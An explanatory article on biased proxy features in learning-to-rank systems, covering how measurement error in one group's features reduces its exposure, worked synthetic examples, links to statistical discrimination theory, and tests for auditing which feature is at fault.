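# Biased Proxy Features in Ranking: Detecting Them and Training a Ranker to Discount Them

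## Rankers, exposure and features that are less reliable for one group

Search engines, job sites and online marketplaces usually order their results with a ranker, a model that scores each item for how well it answers a query and lists the items from highest score to lowest. The ranker works from features, which are recorded facts about each item. Some features are proxies for a quality nobody can observe directly, as a past salary might be for how good an employee is. A biased proxy feature is a less reliable measure of that quality for one group than for another. Because people mostly look at the top of a list, a modest error in such a feature can substantially reduce the attention a group receives.

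### How a ranker learns an order

Learning to rank means training a ranker on examples. Each example has a query, such as an employer's search for a software engineer, and a set of candidate items, in this case the applicants. A feature vector describes each candidate in numbers, such as years of experience or the share of the required skills that the applicant lists. Each candidate also has a relevance label, which rates how well it answers the query. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, mention two common sources of labels, expert annotation and the probability that a user clicks. Training adjusts a scoring function, which turns a feature vector into a single number, until sorting by that number puts the candidates with high labels near the top. After training, the ranker scores new candidates from their features alone, because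 they have no labels.

The standard measure of a ranking's quality is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). An item with label rel at position j adds (2^rel − 1) / log₂(1 + j) to the list's DCG. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, so a perfect list scores 1. For example, if three items have labels 2, 1 and 0, their gains (2^rel − 1) are 3, 1 and 0. In the right order, their DCG is 3 + 0.63 = 3.63. Swapping the top two lowers it to 1 + 1.89 = 2.89, for an nDCG of 0.80.

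That formula does not depend on who the items are. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on hiring software, points out that a ranker can have a high overall nDCG and still systematically demote one demographic variant of the candidates.

### Exposure and merit

The discount in nDCG, 1/log₂(1 + j), can also serve as a rough estimate of how much attention position j gets. The weight is 1 for the top position, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. An item's exposure is the average attention it receives across the positions in which it may appear. Under a fixed ordering, exposure is the weight of the item's position. A stochastic ranker draws an ordering at random from a learned distribution, so exposure is the average weight over the draws. The logarithmic curve is a convention. Singh and Joachims (2019) note in *Policy Learning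 for Fairness in Ranking* that the operator of a live system can measure the real curve with eye tracking or estimate it by swapping items around.

They use ten job candidates to show what such a curve can do. Five men each have a 0.89 probability of relevance (that an employer will invite them to interview, say), and five women each have 0.88. Sorting by relevance puts the men in positions 1 to 5, where the weights average 0.59, and the women in positions 6 to 10, where they average 0.32. A gap of about 1% in relevance therefore becomes a 46% gap in exposure. This order barely benefits the employers, since putting all the women first would lower the DCG (counting relevance itself as the gain) by only a third of one percent. A stochastic ranker that flipped a coin between the two orders would give both groups an average exposure of 0.45 and, on average, lower the DCG by half as much.

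The example goes back to *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), which has six applicants with relevances from 0.80 down to 0.75, the three men again ahead of the three women. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, which appears to be the difference between the men's average weight, 0.71, and the women's, 0.39. As a proportion of the men's exposure, the loss is 45%.

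Whether the outcome is unfair depends on the candidates' merit, which in this field means the quantity that entitles an item to exposure, usually some function of relevance. The 2019 paper lets whoever runs the system choose the function (the options include relevance, its square and its square root) and requires exposure in proportion to it. If merit is relevance itself, the women should get about 99% of the men's exposure, but sorting gives them 54%. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) raises a more basic problem: relevance is only a proxy for an item's worthiness, which the paper finds has remained undefined.

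In the ten-candidate example, the estimates are correct and sorting alone causes the harm. But suppose the women's true figure were 0.95 and the estimate came out at 0.88 because one of the features understated their merit. The women would then get too little exposure even if it were allocated in exact proportion to estimated merit.

### Three faults in the data

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides useful terms for describing how an estimate goes wrong. Many of the qualities that a system tries to measure are what Jacobs and Wallach call unobservable constructs. Socioeconomic status, for example, can't be observed directly, so analysts use an observable property such as income as a proxy. This assumes that income tracks status and that the recorded income is correct. Either assumption can fail, in general or for one group in particular.

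Recording error is the easier of the two to express as an equation. The recorded value equals the true value plus an error, and in the best case the errors average zero and have the same small spread for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach's counterexample is height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error is correlated with gender.

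A measured property can fail to track the construct it stands for even when the records are perfect. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring or promotion tool that uses "past salary", averaged over three years, as a proxy for employee quality. Even if every payroll figure is correct, the average understates the quality of a group that an employer has paid less for the same work, and a ranker cannot distinguish this from a typing error.

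A feature that is wrong in either way for one group is a corrupted feature. It is easy to confuse with two other faults, partly because all three can lead to the same complaint, that a group is ranked too low.

One of these is a corrupted relevance label. The features may be fine, but the judgments the ranker learns to imitate are skewed. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on repairing labels, uses the term "group-dependent noise" for label errors whose probability depends on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Labels can also be missing selectively. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Even the six-applicant example may have skewed labels. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the men's small advantage might come from 3% of employers being biased,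 but they do not investigate it further.

An input can also give away group membership. A women's college on a résumé may be accurate information, but it also indicates the applicant's likely sex. If the labels reflect prejudice, the ranker can use that signal to reproduce it, which is one reason deleting the sex column may change little. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) make this point about sensitive attributes in general in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*.

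These faults need different remedies. When a feature is corrupted but the labels are sound, the training data still contain the truth about the disadvantaged group, so a training method can check the ranker's output against it. Corrupted labels remove that check. Researchers who simulate bias keep the two faults separate for this or similar reasons. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) sets the probabilities of label bias and of measurement bias on features with separate parameters, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses college admissions as its case of biased features and lending as its case of biased labels. The subject here is the corrupted feature, and the other two faults are discussed where they interfere with fixing it.

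### Missing, understated or noisy

A feature can be corrupted for one group in at least three ways, and real data supply an example of each.

The value may be missing, or stored as zero. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of college applicants who have no grades in Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which are college-level classes taught in many US high schools, because their school doesn't offer any. The empty field then gives information about the school but not about the student. In 2024–25, 49% of Native American public high school students attended a school with at least five AP courses, compared with 76% of White, 75% of Black, 82% of Hispanic and 93% of Asian students (College Board, *AP National and State Data*). A team that checked this feature only for Black and White applicants would find almost no difference in availability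 and might wrongly conclude that the feature is sound. Availability differs even more by location. In 2020–21, 86.4% of high schools in large suburbs had students enrolled in AP, compared with 24.2% in remote rural areas (National Center for Education Statistics, 2023).

A value can also be present but shifted downwards. Sora Jun and colleagues studied a home services platform on which customers rated workers from one to five stars. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and are summarized in Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Across nearly 70,000 ratings, non-White workers averaged 4.72 stars and White workers 4.79. That gap could reflect a difference in the work, so the better evidence comes from experiments in which participants rated identical work. There, the racial gap was more pronounced on a five-star scale than on a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down. Even a gap of 0.07 stars matters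 because customers inflate ratings so much that four stars counts as low, according to *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, and because the platform used ratings to calculate pay. Non-White workers earned 91 cents for each dollar that White workers earned.

Star ratings also show that the same number can be a feature or a label, depending on how a platform uses it. The shift in ratings corrupts a feature if the platform feeds past ratings into a ranker that predicts, say, whether a job gets finished properly, but it corrupts the labels if the platform trains the ranker to predict the ratings.

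The least visible form is extra random error. A feature's values may be right on average for both groups but scatter more widely around the truth for one of them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this in US credit scores, using credit reports on 50 million people. They estimate that the noise in minority mortgage applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy, so a better model does not seem to be the cure. Differences in what the credit files contain, such as few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of the gap. This kind of noise need not lower a group's average score, so a comparison of averages can miss it. But it makes strong and weak members of the group harder to tell apart, which makes it harder for a ranker to put the strong ones at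 the top.

Résumés and online profiles are probably the case closest to an ordinary hiring ranker. Zehlike and colleagues list differences in how men and women fill in the sections of online résumés as one cause of unequal exposure. They cite Altenburger, De and colleagues. *Are There Gender Differences in Professional Self-Promotion?* compared the LinkedIn profiles of men and women from top US business schools, matched on location, industry, graduation year and earlier experience. Women were generally less likely to write a Summary, the free-text section near the top of the profile. At Dartmouth, their odds of having one were 0.53 times those of the men. Women were also less likely to describe their jobs at several schools. There was no difference in the Honors field, and whether men or women were more likely to list at least one skill varied by school.

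A ranker that counts words in free-text fields would thus have less information about these women than about equally qualified men. The study does not establish whether recruiters' decisions suffer. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) describes earlier work in which women were more likely to complete additional sections and wrote more text. Because the results differ, the group that a profile feature understates needs to be measured on the data at hand.

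### A small example with one bad feature

Real data rarely include the true values, so Singh and Joachims built a synthetic dataset for their 2019 paper in which everything is known. It has 100 queries with 10 items each, on average 8 from a majority group and 2 from a minority. Every item gets two values, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 3. Its relevance is x₁ + x₂, capped at 5, and the cap affects about one item in eighteen. The draw doesn't depend on group, so average relevance is just under 3 in both groups.

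The dataset then corrupts only the minority items, by replacing their x₂ with zero. The relevance labels still reflect the original values, so a majority item's features determine its relevance exactly, while a minority item's features retain only x₁.

For example, a majority item and a minority item might both have x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 2.4, and so a relevance of 3.6. The ranker receives (1.2, 2.4) for the majority item and (1.2, 0) for the minority item. If it gives x₂ any positive weight, it ranks the minority item lower even though the two are equally relevant.

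Replacing the minority's x₂ with zero lowers it by 1.5 on average and erases the differences within the group. Adding 1.5 back to every minority item would correct the average, but an item whose true x₂ was 2.9 would still have the same recorded value as one whose true x₂ was 0.1.

The zero also identifies an item's group perfectly, since a uniform draw almost never lands on exactly zero. A decision tree could branch on it and score minority items by a separate rule. Singh and Joachims train a linear scoring function, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, which cannot do this because it applies the same x₂ weight to both groups.

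## How one corrupted feature lowers a group's exposure

Every minority item in the synthetic dataset has a recorded x₂ of zero, so the minority loses more exposure the more heavily the ranker weights x₂ relative to x₁. Training for accuracy alone lowers that weight somewhat, because x₂ is wrong for a fifth of the items, but most of the harm remains. The calculations below use Singh and Joachims' set-up but do not appear in their paper. They ignore the cap on relevance at 5, so relevance is x₁ + x₂ and averages exactly 3 in both groups.

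### The weight that accuracy alone produces

Linear regression predicts relevance by choosing a weight for each feature, plus a constant called the intercept, to minimize the average squared error. Suppose a team fits one regression to all the items and leaves out group membership. The feature x₁ is correct for everyone and unrelated to x₂, so it gets its true weight of 1.

The weight on x₂ is the covariance between recorded and true values (how far they move together) divided by the variance of the recorded values (how widely they spread). A uniform draw between 0 and 3 averages 1.5, and its square averages 3. Since 80% of items keep their true x₂ and the rest have a zero, the recorded value averages 1.2 and its square averages 2.4. The variance is therefore 2.4 − 1.2² = 0.96 and the covariance is 2.4 − 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.6, for a weight of 0.6 / 0.96 = 0.625. An intercept of 0.75 brings the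 average prediction up to 3. The fitted formula is:

predicted relevance = 0.75 + x₁ + 0.625x₂

The weight falls below 1 because a low x₂ corresponds to different true values in the two groups. A majority item recorded near zero has a true value near zero, while minority items recorded at zero have true values that average 1.5. The regression fits a single straight line to both groups, which raises the low end of the line and flattens its slope.

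The formula predicts an average relevance of 2.25 for the minority and about 3.19 for the majority, when both should be 3. The minority's error is larger but applies to fewer items, so the errors cancel across the whole dataset, and a team that checked only the overall average error would find nothing wrong. The two items described earlier, with features (1.2, 2.4) and (1.2, 0), both have a true relevance of 3.6, but the formula predicts 3.45 for the first and 1.95 for the second.

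Training for accuracy lowers the weight on x₂ less when the minority is smaller, so smaller groups get less protection. If the minority makes up a share p of the items, the weight is 1 / (1 + 3p). That is 0.4 when the groups are equally large, 0.625 at the dataset's 20% and 0.87 when the minority is 5% of items. Even if nearly every item had a corrupted x₂, the weight would fall only to about 0.25.

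A regression that received group membership as an input would instead give x₂ its full weight of 1 and add the missing 1.5 points to every minority item, making the average prediction 3 in both groups. The differences within the minority would still be lost, so minority predictions would run only from 1.5 to 4.5, against 0 to 6 for the majority, and one majority item in eight would score above every possible minority item. Many operators are unwilling or not allowed to use group membership this way, so most of what follows concerns a group-blind ranker, which does not receive group membership as an input.

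Rankers trained for nDCG can lower the corrupted feature's weight even less than regression does. When Singh and Joachims trained their linear ranker mainly for nDCG, with little emphasis on fairness, it learned roughly equal weights for the two features. This is probably because nDCG depends only on the order of the items. In a list of eight majority and two minority items, 28 of the 45 pairs consist of two majority items, and equal weights order all 28 correctly. Squared error also penalizes predictions for being too low, as all of the minority's are.

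### From weights to positions

The order depends only on t, the weight on x₂ divided by the weight on x₁, since the intercept is the same for every item. A minority item then scores x₁ and a majority item scores x₁ + tx₂. The minority item ranks higher only if its lead on x₁ exceeds the majority item's tx₂.

To find how often that happens, rescale both features to run from 0 to 1. The difference between two independent uniform draws exceeds a value d with probability (1 − d)²/2. Here d is t times another uniform draw, and averaging over that draw gives the probability that a random minority item outranks a random majority item:

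(1 − t + t²/3) / 2

The table applies this formula to three values of t. It also gives the average exposure in a list of exactly eight majority and two minority items, sorted by score, with the same position weights as before.

| Weight on x₂ relative to x₁ (t) | Chance that a minority item outranks a majority item | Average exposure, minority | Average exposure, majority | Minority as a share of majority |
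|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 17% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 0.625 (pooled regression) | 25% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 71% |
| 0 (x₂ ignored) | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% |

Moving from equal weights to the regression's weight closes only about a seventh of the exposure gap. To close it entirely, the ranker would have to ignore x₂ and order the majority items using half the available information. Training for accuracy alone will not make the ranker ignore x₂, because x₂ is a perfect measure for four items in five.

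The averages also don't show that minority items with the highest true x₂ lose the most. A minority item with the highest possible relevance, 6, has a true x₂ of 3 but a recorded x₂ of zero. Under equal weights, half of all majority items outrank it, so it lands in about fifth place on average. A minority item whose true x₂ is close to zero loses almost nothing.

### Noise that averages zero

A feature can do damage even if its errors average zero in every group. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, start from a standard result about regression called attenuation. Suppose a true value z determines the target with slope β, but the recorded value is z plus random noise. The slope that regression learns is

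β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the true values do, the slope is half what it should be. The smaller slope makes sense for prediction, because an unusually high recorded value is probably high partly by luck, so the best guess is closer to the average. Leaving a feature out has the same effect as infinite noise, which reduces its weight to zero.

Their main finding is that the same noise for everyone still leads to different errors for different groups, even with unlimited data and correct labels. In their example, the target is the true value itself. Two-thirds of people belong to a group whose true values average 1, and one-third to a group whose true values average 4. Everyone's recorded value carries noise with variance 1. The learned slope is 8/11 and the intercept is 6/11. The prediction for an average member of the higher group is therefore 3.45 instead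 of 4, and for an average member of the lower group it is 1.27 instead of 1. (One sentence in the paper gives the group sizes the other way round, but only these sizes produce its slope and intercept.)

Noise of this kind pulls every group's predictions towards the overall average, so here it makes predictions too low for the group that does better. When the ranker has only one feature, the noise doesn't change the order of the list, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, 8/11.

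With several features, equal noise can change the order, because it lowers the weight of the noisy feature relative to the others. Suppose quality is again x₁ + x₂ and two groups of equal size have the same average quality, but one averages a point higher on x₁ and the other a point higher on x₂. Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If everyone's x₂ carries noise of variance 1, Khani and Liang's formula gives weights of 0.91 for x₁ and 0.55 for x₂. The group that is strong on x₂ then scores 0.36 points lower on average, and a random member of it outranks a random member of the other group only 41% of the time. Although x₂ is measured equally well for both groups, this group ranks lower because its strength is in the feature that is harder to measure.

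Khani and Liang checked their theory by adding noise to three real datasets. They predicted crime rates in US communities (grouped by race), the final grades of secondary school students (by sex) and the final grade averages of law students (by race and, separately, by sex). When they left group membership out of the regression, noise widened the gap between the groups' average errors in every case except law students grouped by sex. Men and women in that dataset had almost identical average grades, so the theory predicts no gap there.

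Adding group membership as an input removes the gap in average errors by making each group's predictions right on average, but two equally good people can then get quite different scores. In the example with averages of 1 and 4, a regression that includes group membership predicts 1.8 points more for a member of the higher group than for a member of the lower group with the same recorded value. The prediction relies more on group membership as the features get noisier.

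### When the noise affects one group only

Noise in one group's scores can raise or lower that group's exposure, depending on how the ranker uses the scores. To see both outcomes, suppose true quality has the same normal distribution in two groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. The recorded score is exact for one group and includes noise of variance 1 for the other. Anyone who scores above 1.28 makes the top of the list, which admits 10% of the exactly measured group.

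| | Share of the group above the cut | Their average true quality | Share of members truly above 1.28 who make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly measured group | 10% | 1.75 | 100% |
| Noisy group, raw scores | 18% | 1.03 | 67% |
| Noisy group, best estimates | 3.5% | 1.56 | 22% |

Ranking by raw scores puts more of the noisy group above a high cut, because noise spreads the group's scores more widely. But many of those members are there by luck, and a third of the members who truly belong above the cut miss it.

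The outcome reverses if the ranker uses the best estimate of each person's quality. By the attenuation formula, that estimate is half the recorded score for members of the noisy group, so they need a recorded score of 2.56 to reach the cut, and very few have one. The group's strongest members therefore lose out under both methods, although comparing group averages would show a gain under one and a loss under the other.

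*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version for a decision maker who selects a fixed share of candidates. When that share is under half, selecting by raw scores favors the noisy group, while selecting by best estimates favors the precisely measured one. Both effects reverse when the share is over half, since the noisy group also has more very low scores. A few top positions get most of the exposure in a ranked list, so the first case is usually the relevant one.

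They also find that requiring equal selection rates always raises the average quality of the people selected, compared with using raw scores. In the example above, equal rates would raise the noisy group's cutoff from 1.28 to about 1.81, which screens out some people whose scores overstate their quality. The result assumes that true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups. It can also fail when the decision maker draws up a shortlist and then observes true quality before choosing. For some shortlist sizes, equal rates at the first stage lower the quality of the final selection.

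In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) derived the same pattern for a system that decides which users of a dating platform will receive messages from other people's AI agents, where exposure may be unwelcome. When few users are selected, noise in a group's scores means that more of its members are contacted and that those selected are less receptive on average. Exposure benefits job candidates, so the same noise would bring their group more exposure but give it to the wrong members.

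They also estimated how much the noise differed between groups in their own survey of 2,499 users. The uncertainty in the scores was nearly the same for men and women but differed by 7.5% between the two language versions of the questionnaire. Blattner and Nelson estimated a much larger gap for US credit scores, a ratio of 2.2, so the size of the problem varies a lot between applications.

A trained ranker's effect on exposure depends largely on whether it can tell the groups apart. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that applying the same order-preserving rescaling to everyone's scores does not change who is selected. A group-blind ranker with a single noisy score therefore keeps the raw-score order, however it was trained. If the ranker receives group membership, or other features that reveal it, training for accuracy pushes it towards the best estimates and so towards giving the noisy group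 less exposure. A ranker with many features, some of which partly reveal group membership, could fall anywhere between these two outcomes. Rastogi and Joachims argue that neither equal numbers nor equal exposure is fair when uncertainty differs between groups in this way, and propose selecting an equal proportion of each group's expected relevance.

### The same problem in labor economics

Economists worked through much of this in the 1970s, while trying to explain why equally productive groups might earn different wages. The best-known model comes from Edmund Phelps, who published it in 1972. In the version that Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analyze, an employer sees a test score that equals a worker's skill plus random error. The employer then pays each worker the best estimate of their skill:

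(1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

Here γ is the test's reliability, the same ratio of variances as in the attenuation formula. The more reliable the test, the more weight the worker's own score gets and the less the group average gets.

Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that group differences can enter this model in two ways. If one group has lower average skill, its members earn less than members of the other group with the same test score. If average skill is equal but the test is less reliable for one group, its high scorers earn less than people with the same scores in the other group, and its low scorers earn more.

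Aigner and Cain objected that unequal reliability alone is not economic discrimination, because the high scorers' losses and the low scorers' gains cancel, so both groups earn the same on average. This holds as long as the employer hires everyone. If the employer hires only from the top of the distribution, the low scorers get nothing, so their gains no longer offset the high scorers' losses. In an extreme case, the test is perfect for White workers and useless for Black workers, and the employer hires only people whose estimated skill is far enough above average to cover hiring costs. About half the White workers get jobs, but no Black workers do, because the employer estimates that each of them has average skill.

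A ranked list is much more like hiring from the top than like paying everyone. Competition makes the effect stronger. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which employers have more information about one group than about another. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the group employers know more about fills every job approaches one. By the same logic, if a ranker orders candidates by its best estimate of each one, a search with thousands of candidates and ten visible results could shut out a group that is only somewhat harder to assess.

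Aigner and Cain doubted that these models explained much of the discrimination in real labor markets, in part because a large enough pay gap would give someone a reason to develop a better test. They thought hiring from the top better described college admissions. Their doubts about how much the theory explains do not affect the arithmetic.

Unlike a group-blind ranker, Phelps's employer knows which group each worker belongs to. Aigner and Cain note that a test that understates one group by a constant amount is therefore harmless, since the employer can add the amount back. A group-blind ranker cannot make this correction, so a constant understatement directly lowers the group's position. Neither can remove random error, because the information needed to do so is missing.

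*Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) uses small examples to compare an understated test score with an unreliable one. Each example has four Black and four White applicants, with two qualified in each group, and the firm hires everyone who passes the test. The understating test passes one Black applicant, who is qualified, and three White applicants, two of whom are qualified. The unreliable test passes two qualified White applicants and two Black applicants, only one of whom is qualified.

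The two faults have opposite effects on the quality of the group's members who reach the top. When a score understates a group, those members are better on average than the others there, because they had to be better to get the same score. They are worse on average when a group-blind ranker relies on a score that is merely noisier for the group. If a feature has both faults, as the zeroed x₂ does, these effects can offset each other.

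### How heavily trained rankers rely on a proxy

The calculations so far use simple linear models. In *Bias Robustness of Genetic Multi-Criteria Sorting versus Learned Rankers under Proxy Skew* (October 2026), Shevchuk, Pérez Malla and Wissgott tested how closely standard rankers follow a proxy when the labels are clean. The rankers were LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and RankSVM, which is linear. For each dataset, they chose as the proxy one feature that correlates with relevance but lies outside the stated purpose of the search. They trained the rankers on 50 queries with clean relevance labels and tested them on 50 others.

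The table compares the proxy's correlation with the relevance labels to its correlation with the order that the trained rankers produced. The last column shows how much LightGBM's nDCG dropped without the proxy.

| Dataset | Proxy | Correlation with labels | Correlation with the rankers' order | nDCG lost without the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANDS (product search) | Number of reviews | 0.25 | 0.59 to 0.87 | 0.022 |
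| Baidu (web search) | Document length | 0.41 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.162 |
| Expedia (hotel search) | Brand | 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.73 | 0.128 |
| MSLR (web search) | Click count | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.370 |

On WANDS, the rankers' order correlated with the review count far more strongly than relevance did. The correlation was 0.59 for LightGBM, 0.79 for XGBoost and 0.87 for RankSVM. The gap was smaller on Baidu and absent on MSLR, where the rankers followed the click count about as closely as an accurate ranker might be expected to. A ranker can therefore rely heavily on a proxy even with clean labels, but it does not always do so.

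There are reasons to treat the figures with caution. The researchers work at two Vienna companies, danube.ai solutions and mypaperwork.ai, and the paper promotes an alternative sorting method that underlies danube's product. Fifty queries is a small sample. LightGBM's nDCG on WANDS was 0.975 here but 0.802 in another of the paper's tests that also used clean labels but had different features, so the proxy tests may have been unusually easy.

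The researchers also did not study demographic groups, so the tests don't show whether review counts understate the merit of any particular group of sellers. If the counts did, much of that error would carry over to the group's exposure, because the rankers rely heavily on review counts.

The small loss of accuracy on WANDS is perhaps the most useful result. LightGBM's order followed the review count closely, yet leaving the count out lowered nDCG by only 0.022. This is probably because the relevance labels are coarse, so many products share the same grade. nDCG does not depend on how a ranker orders equally relevant products, so sorting them by review count doesn't lower the score, but it still places products with fewer reviews lower on the page.

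## Finding out which feature is at fault

A team that suspects a corrupted feature can run the six tests in the table, which are listed roughly in order of effort. The auditors need to know each item's group, at least for a sample, but the ranker does not need this information.

| Test | Other data needed | What a corrupted feature produces |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each feature's values by group | Features | More missing values, a lower average or a different spread in one group |
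| Compare prediction errors by group | Predictions, labels | Predictions that are too low on average for one group |
| Relate each feature to relevance, group by group | Features, labels | Different regression lines for the two groups |
| Remove or shuffle a feature | Features, labels, the ranker | More exposure for one group and a better order between groups |
| Compare near-ties | Scores, outcomes | Better outcomes for one group than for others with the same score |
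| Change only the group signal | The ranker, items that can be edited | Often nothing |

Each of these results has at least one other possible cause. The calculations below use the synthetic dataset and again ignore the cap on relevance.

### Feature values and prediction errors

In the synthetic dataset, x₁ averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87 in both groups. The same is true of x₂ in the majority, but in the minority its average and standard deviation are both zero. Real cases are rarely so obvious. A constant understatement lowers only the average, while random error widens only the spread. Auditors should count zeros as well as empty fields, since some databases store a missing number as zero.

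A real difference between groups can look exactly like bias in a feature. For example, if one group is younger, its members will have fewer years of experience on average, and the records will be correct. Comparing feature values between groups therefore only produces a list of features to investigate.

Comparing prediction errors between groups uses the relevance labels. The pooled regression described earlier underrates the minority by 0.75 on average and overrates the majority by about 0.19. A ranker trained only to get the order right produces scores with no particular scale, so the team must first fit a regression that converts them into predicted relevance. *Error Parity Fairness* (2022) supplies significance tests for whether errors differ between groups but does not measure how large the unfairness is.

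In a linear model, a team can trace these errors to a feature. Each feature moves a prediction by its weight times the difference between its value and its overall average. For x₂, this is 0.625 × (0 − 1.2) = −0.75 for every minority item and 0.625 × (1.5 − 1.2) = +0.19 for the average majority item. The average contribution of x₁ is zero in both groups, so x₂ accounts for the whole gap between them.

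*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a version for more complicated models. It calculates each feature's contribution with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, and trains a second model to predict an item's group from those contributions alone. In this example, the second model would be right every time, because x₂ always contributes −0.75 for minority items. But the same would be true if minority items really had no x₂.

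An error gap can also appear when a feature is equally noisy for everyone. Khani and Liang show that the gap in average errors is the sum, over all features, of the weight each feature loses to noise times the difference between the groups' true averages on that feature. With a single feature, equal noise underrates the group with the higher average, so it can't fully explain why a group with the lower average is underrated.

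### Relating each feature to relevance

The next step is to regress relevance on one feature at a time, separately for each group. For x₁, both groups in the synthetic dataset have the same line, relevance = 1.5 + x₁, so x₁ looks sound. For x₂, the majority's line is 1.5 + x₂. The minority's line depends on what happened to its recorded values:

| Minority's recorded x₂ | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
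| Correct | 1 | 1.5 |
| Half a point too low | 1 | 2 |
| Half the true value | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct on average, with random error as variable as the true values | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Always zero | Cannot be estimated | 3 (average relevance at zero) |

A higher intercept with the same slope suggests that the feature is too low by a constant amount, and a flatter slope suggests that it is noisy.

Psychologists call such differences between groups differential prediction and have studied them since the 1960s. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea to T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service. Cleary called a test biased against a subgroup if a common regression line consistently predicted scores that were too high or too low for its members. Cleary compared students' SAT scores with their college grades at three state-supported colleges and found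 little evidence of bias between Black and White students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT may still be biased, since the grades may be even more biased.

The groups' regression lines can differ even when a feature is sound, for example because a regression on a single feature leaves out the others. If minority items averaged a point higher on x₁, their line for x₂ would sit a point higher even if every x₂ value were correct. Adding x₁ to the regression removes this gap, but a team can only add features it has recorded.

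Noise is another reason regressions can differ between groups. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives two theorems on when intercepts can differ even though the tests measure both groups equivalently. In Khani and Liang's example, everyone's score is equally noisy, and the groups differ only in their true averages (1 and 4) and spreads. Separate regressions still give different intercepts and slopes: 0.67 + 0.33x for the lower group and 2 + 0.5x for the higher one.

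Test designers also compare groups in the opposite direction, starting from ability. They consider a question unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest testing a model's features the same way, for example by comparing the incomes of loan applicants from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repaying.

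Matching on the model's own score can be misleading when the model has few features. Suppose a ranker gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight. Among items that score 2, majority items average 1 on each feature, while minority items have an x₁ of 2 and an x₂ of 0. Both features look biased, in opposite directions. Among items whose relevance label is 2, majority items average 1 on each feature, while minority items average 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, which correctly singles out x₂. Matching on trusted labels is therefore safer where they exist.

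### Removing or shuffling a feature

Removing a feature and reranking shows how much it contributes to the exposure gap. A team should also record the effect on accuracy, separately for pairs of items from the same group and pairs from different groups. The table gives the results for lists of eight majority and two minority items. A pair is in the right order if the more relevant item ranks higher.

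| Features used | Average exposure, minority | Average exposure, majority | Majority pairs in the right order | Cross-group pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, equally weighted | 0.32 | 0.49 | 100% | 67% |
| x₁ only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 75% | 75% |
| x₂ only | 0.30 | 0.49 | 75% | 50% |

Removing x₂ closes the exposure gap, but the share of all pairs ranked correctly falls from 88% to 75%. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would keep x₂ and miss its effect on the minority.

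The last column, the share of cross-group pairs in the right order, helps distinguish a corrupted feature from a real difference between the groups. Removing x₂ would close the exposure gap in either case. If minority items really had no x₂ and the labels reflected that, removing it would lower the share from 100% to 67%. Here the share rises from 67% to 75%, so x₂ was making comparisons between the groups worse.

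Shuffling a feature gives similar information without retraining the ranker. Shuffling x₂ across all items makes exposure equal, because minority items then receive the same mix of values as other items. Shuffling x₂ only within each group lowers accuracy but leaves the exposure gap unchanged. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the group difference in x₂ from the effect of the information x₂ carries about individual items.

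These results are harder to interpret when two features carry the same error. Removing one and retraining may change little, because the ranker can rely on the other. Removing both together avoids this problem.

### Comparing near-ties

When two items have almost the same score, a ranker is close to indifferent about their order. If the items from one group consistently turn out to be better than the items they nearly tie with, the ranker is undervaluing that group. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, turned this idea into a test while at Meta. Within each query, they pair an item i from the group with an item j from outside it whose score is equal or slightly higher:

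0 ≤ score(j) − score(i) ≤ ε

The test result is the average of outcome(i) − outcome(j) over all such pairs, where the outcome might be a relevance label, a rating or a click. A positive result means the group is undervalued.

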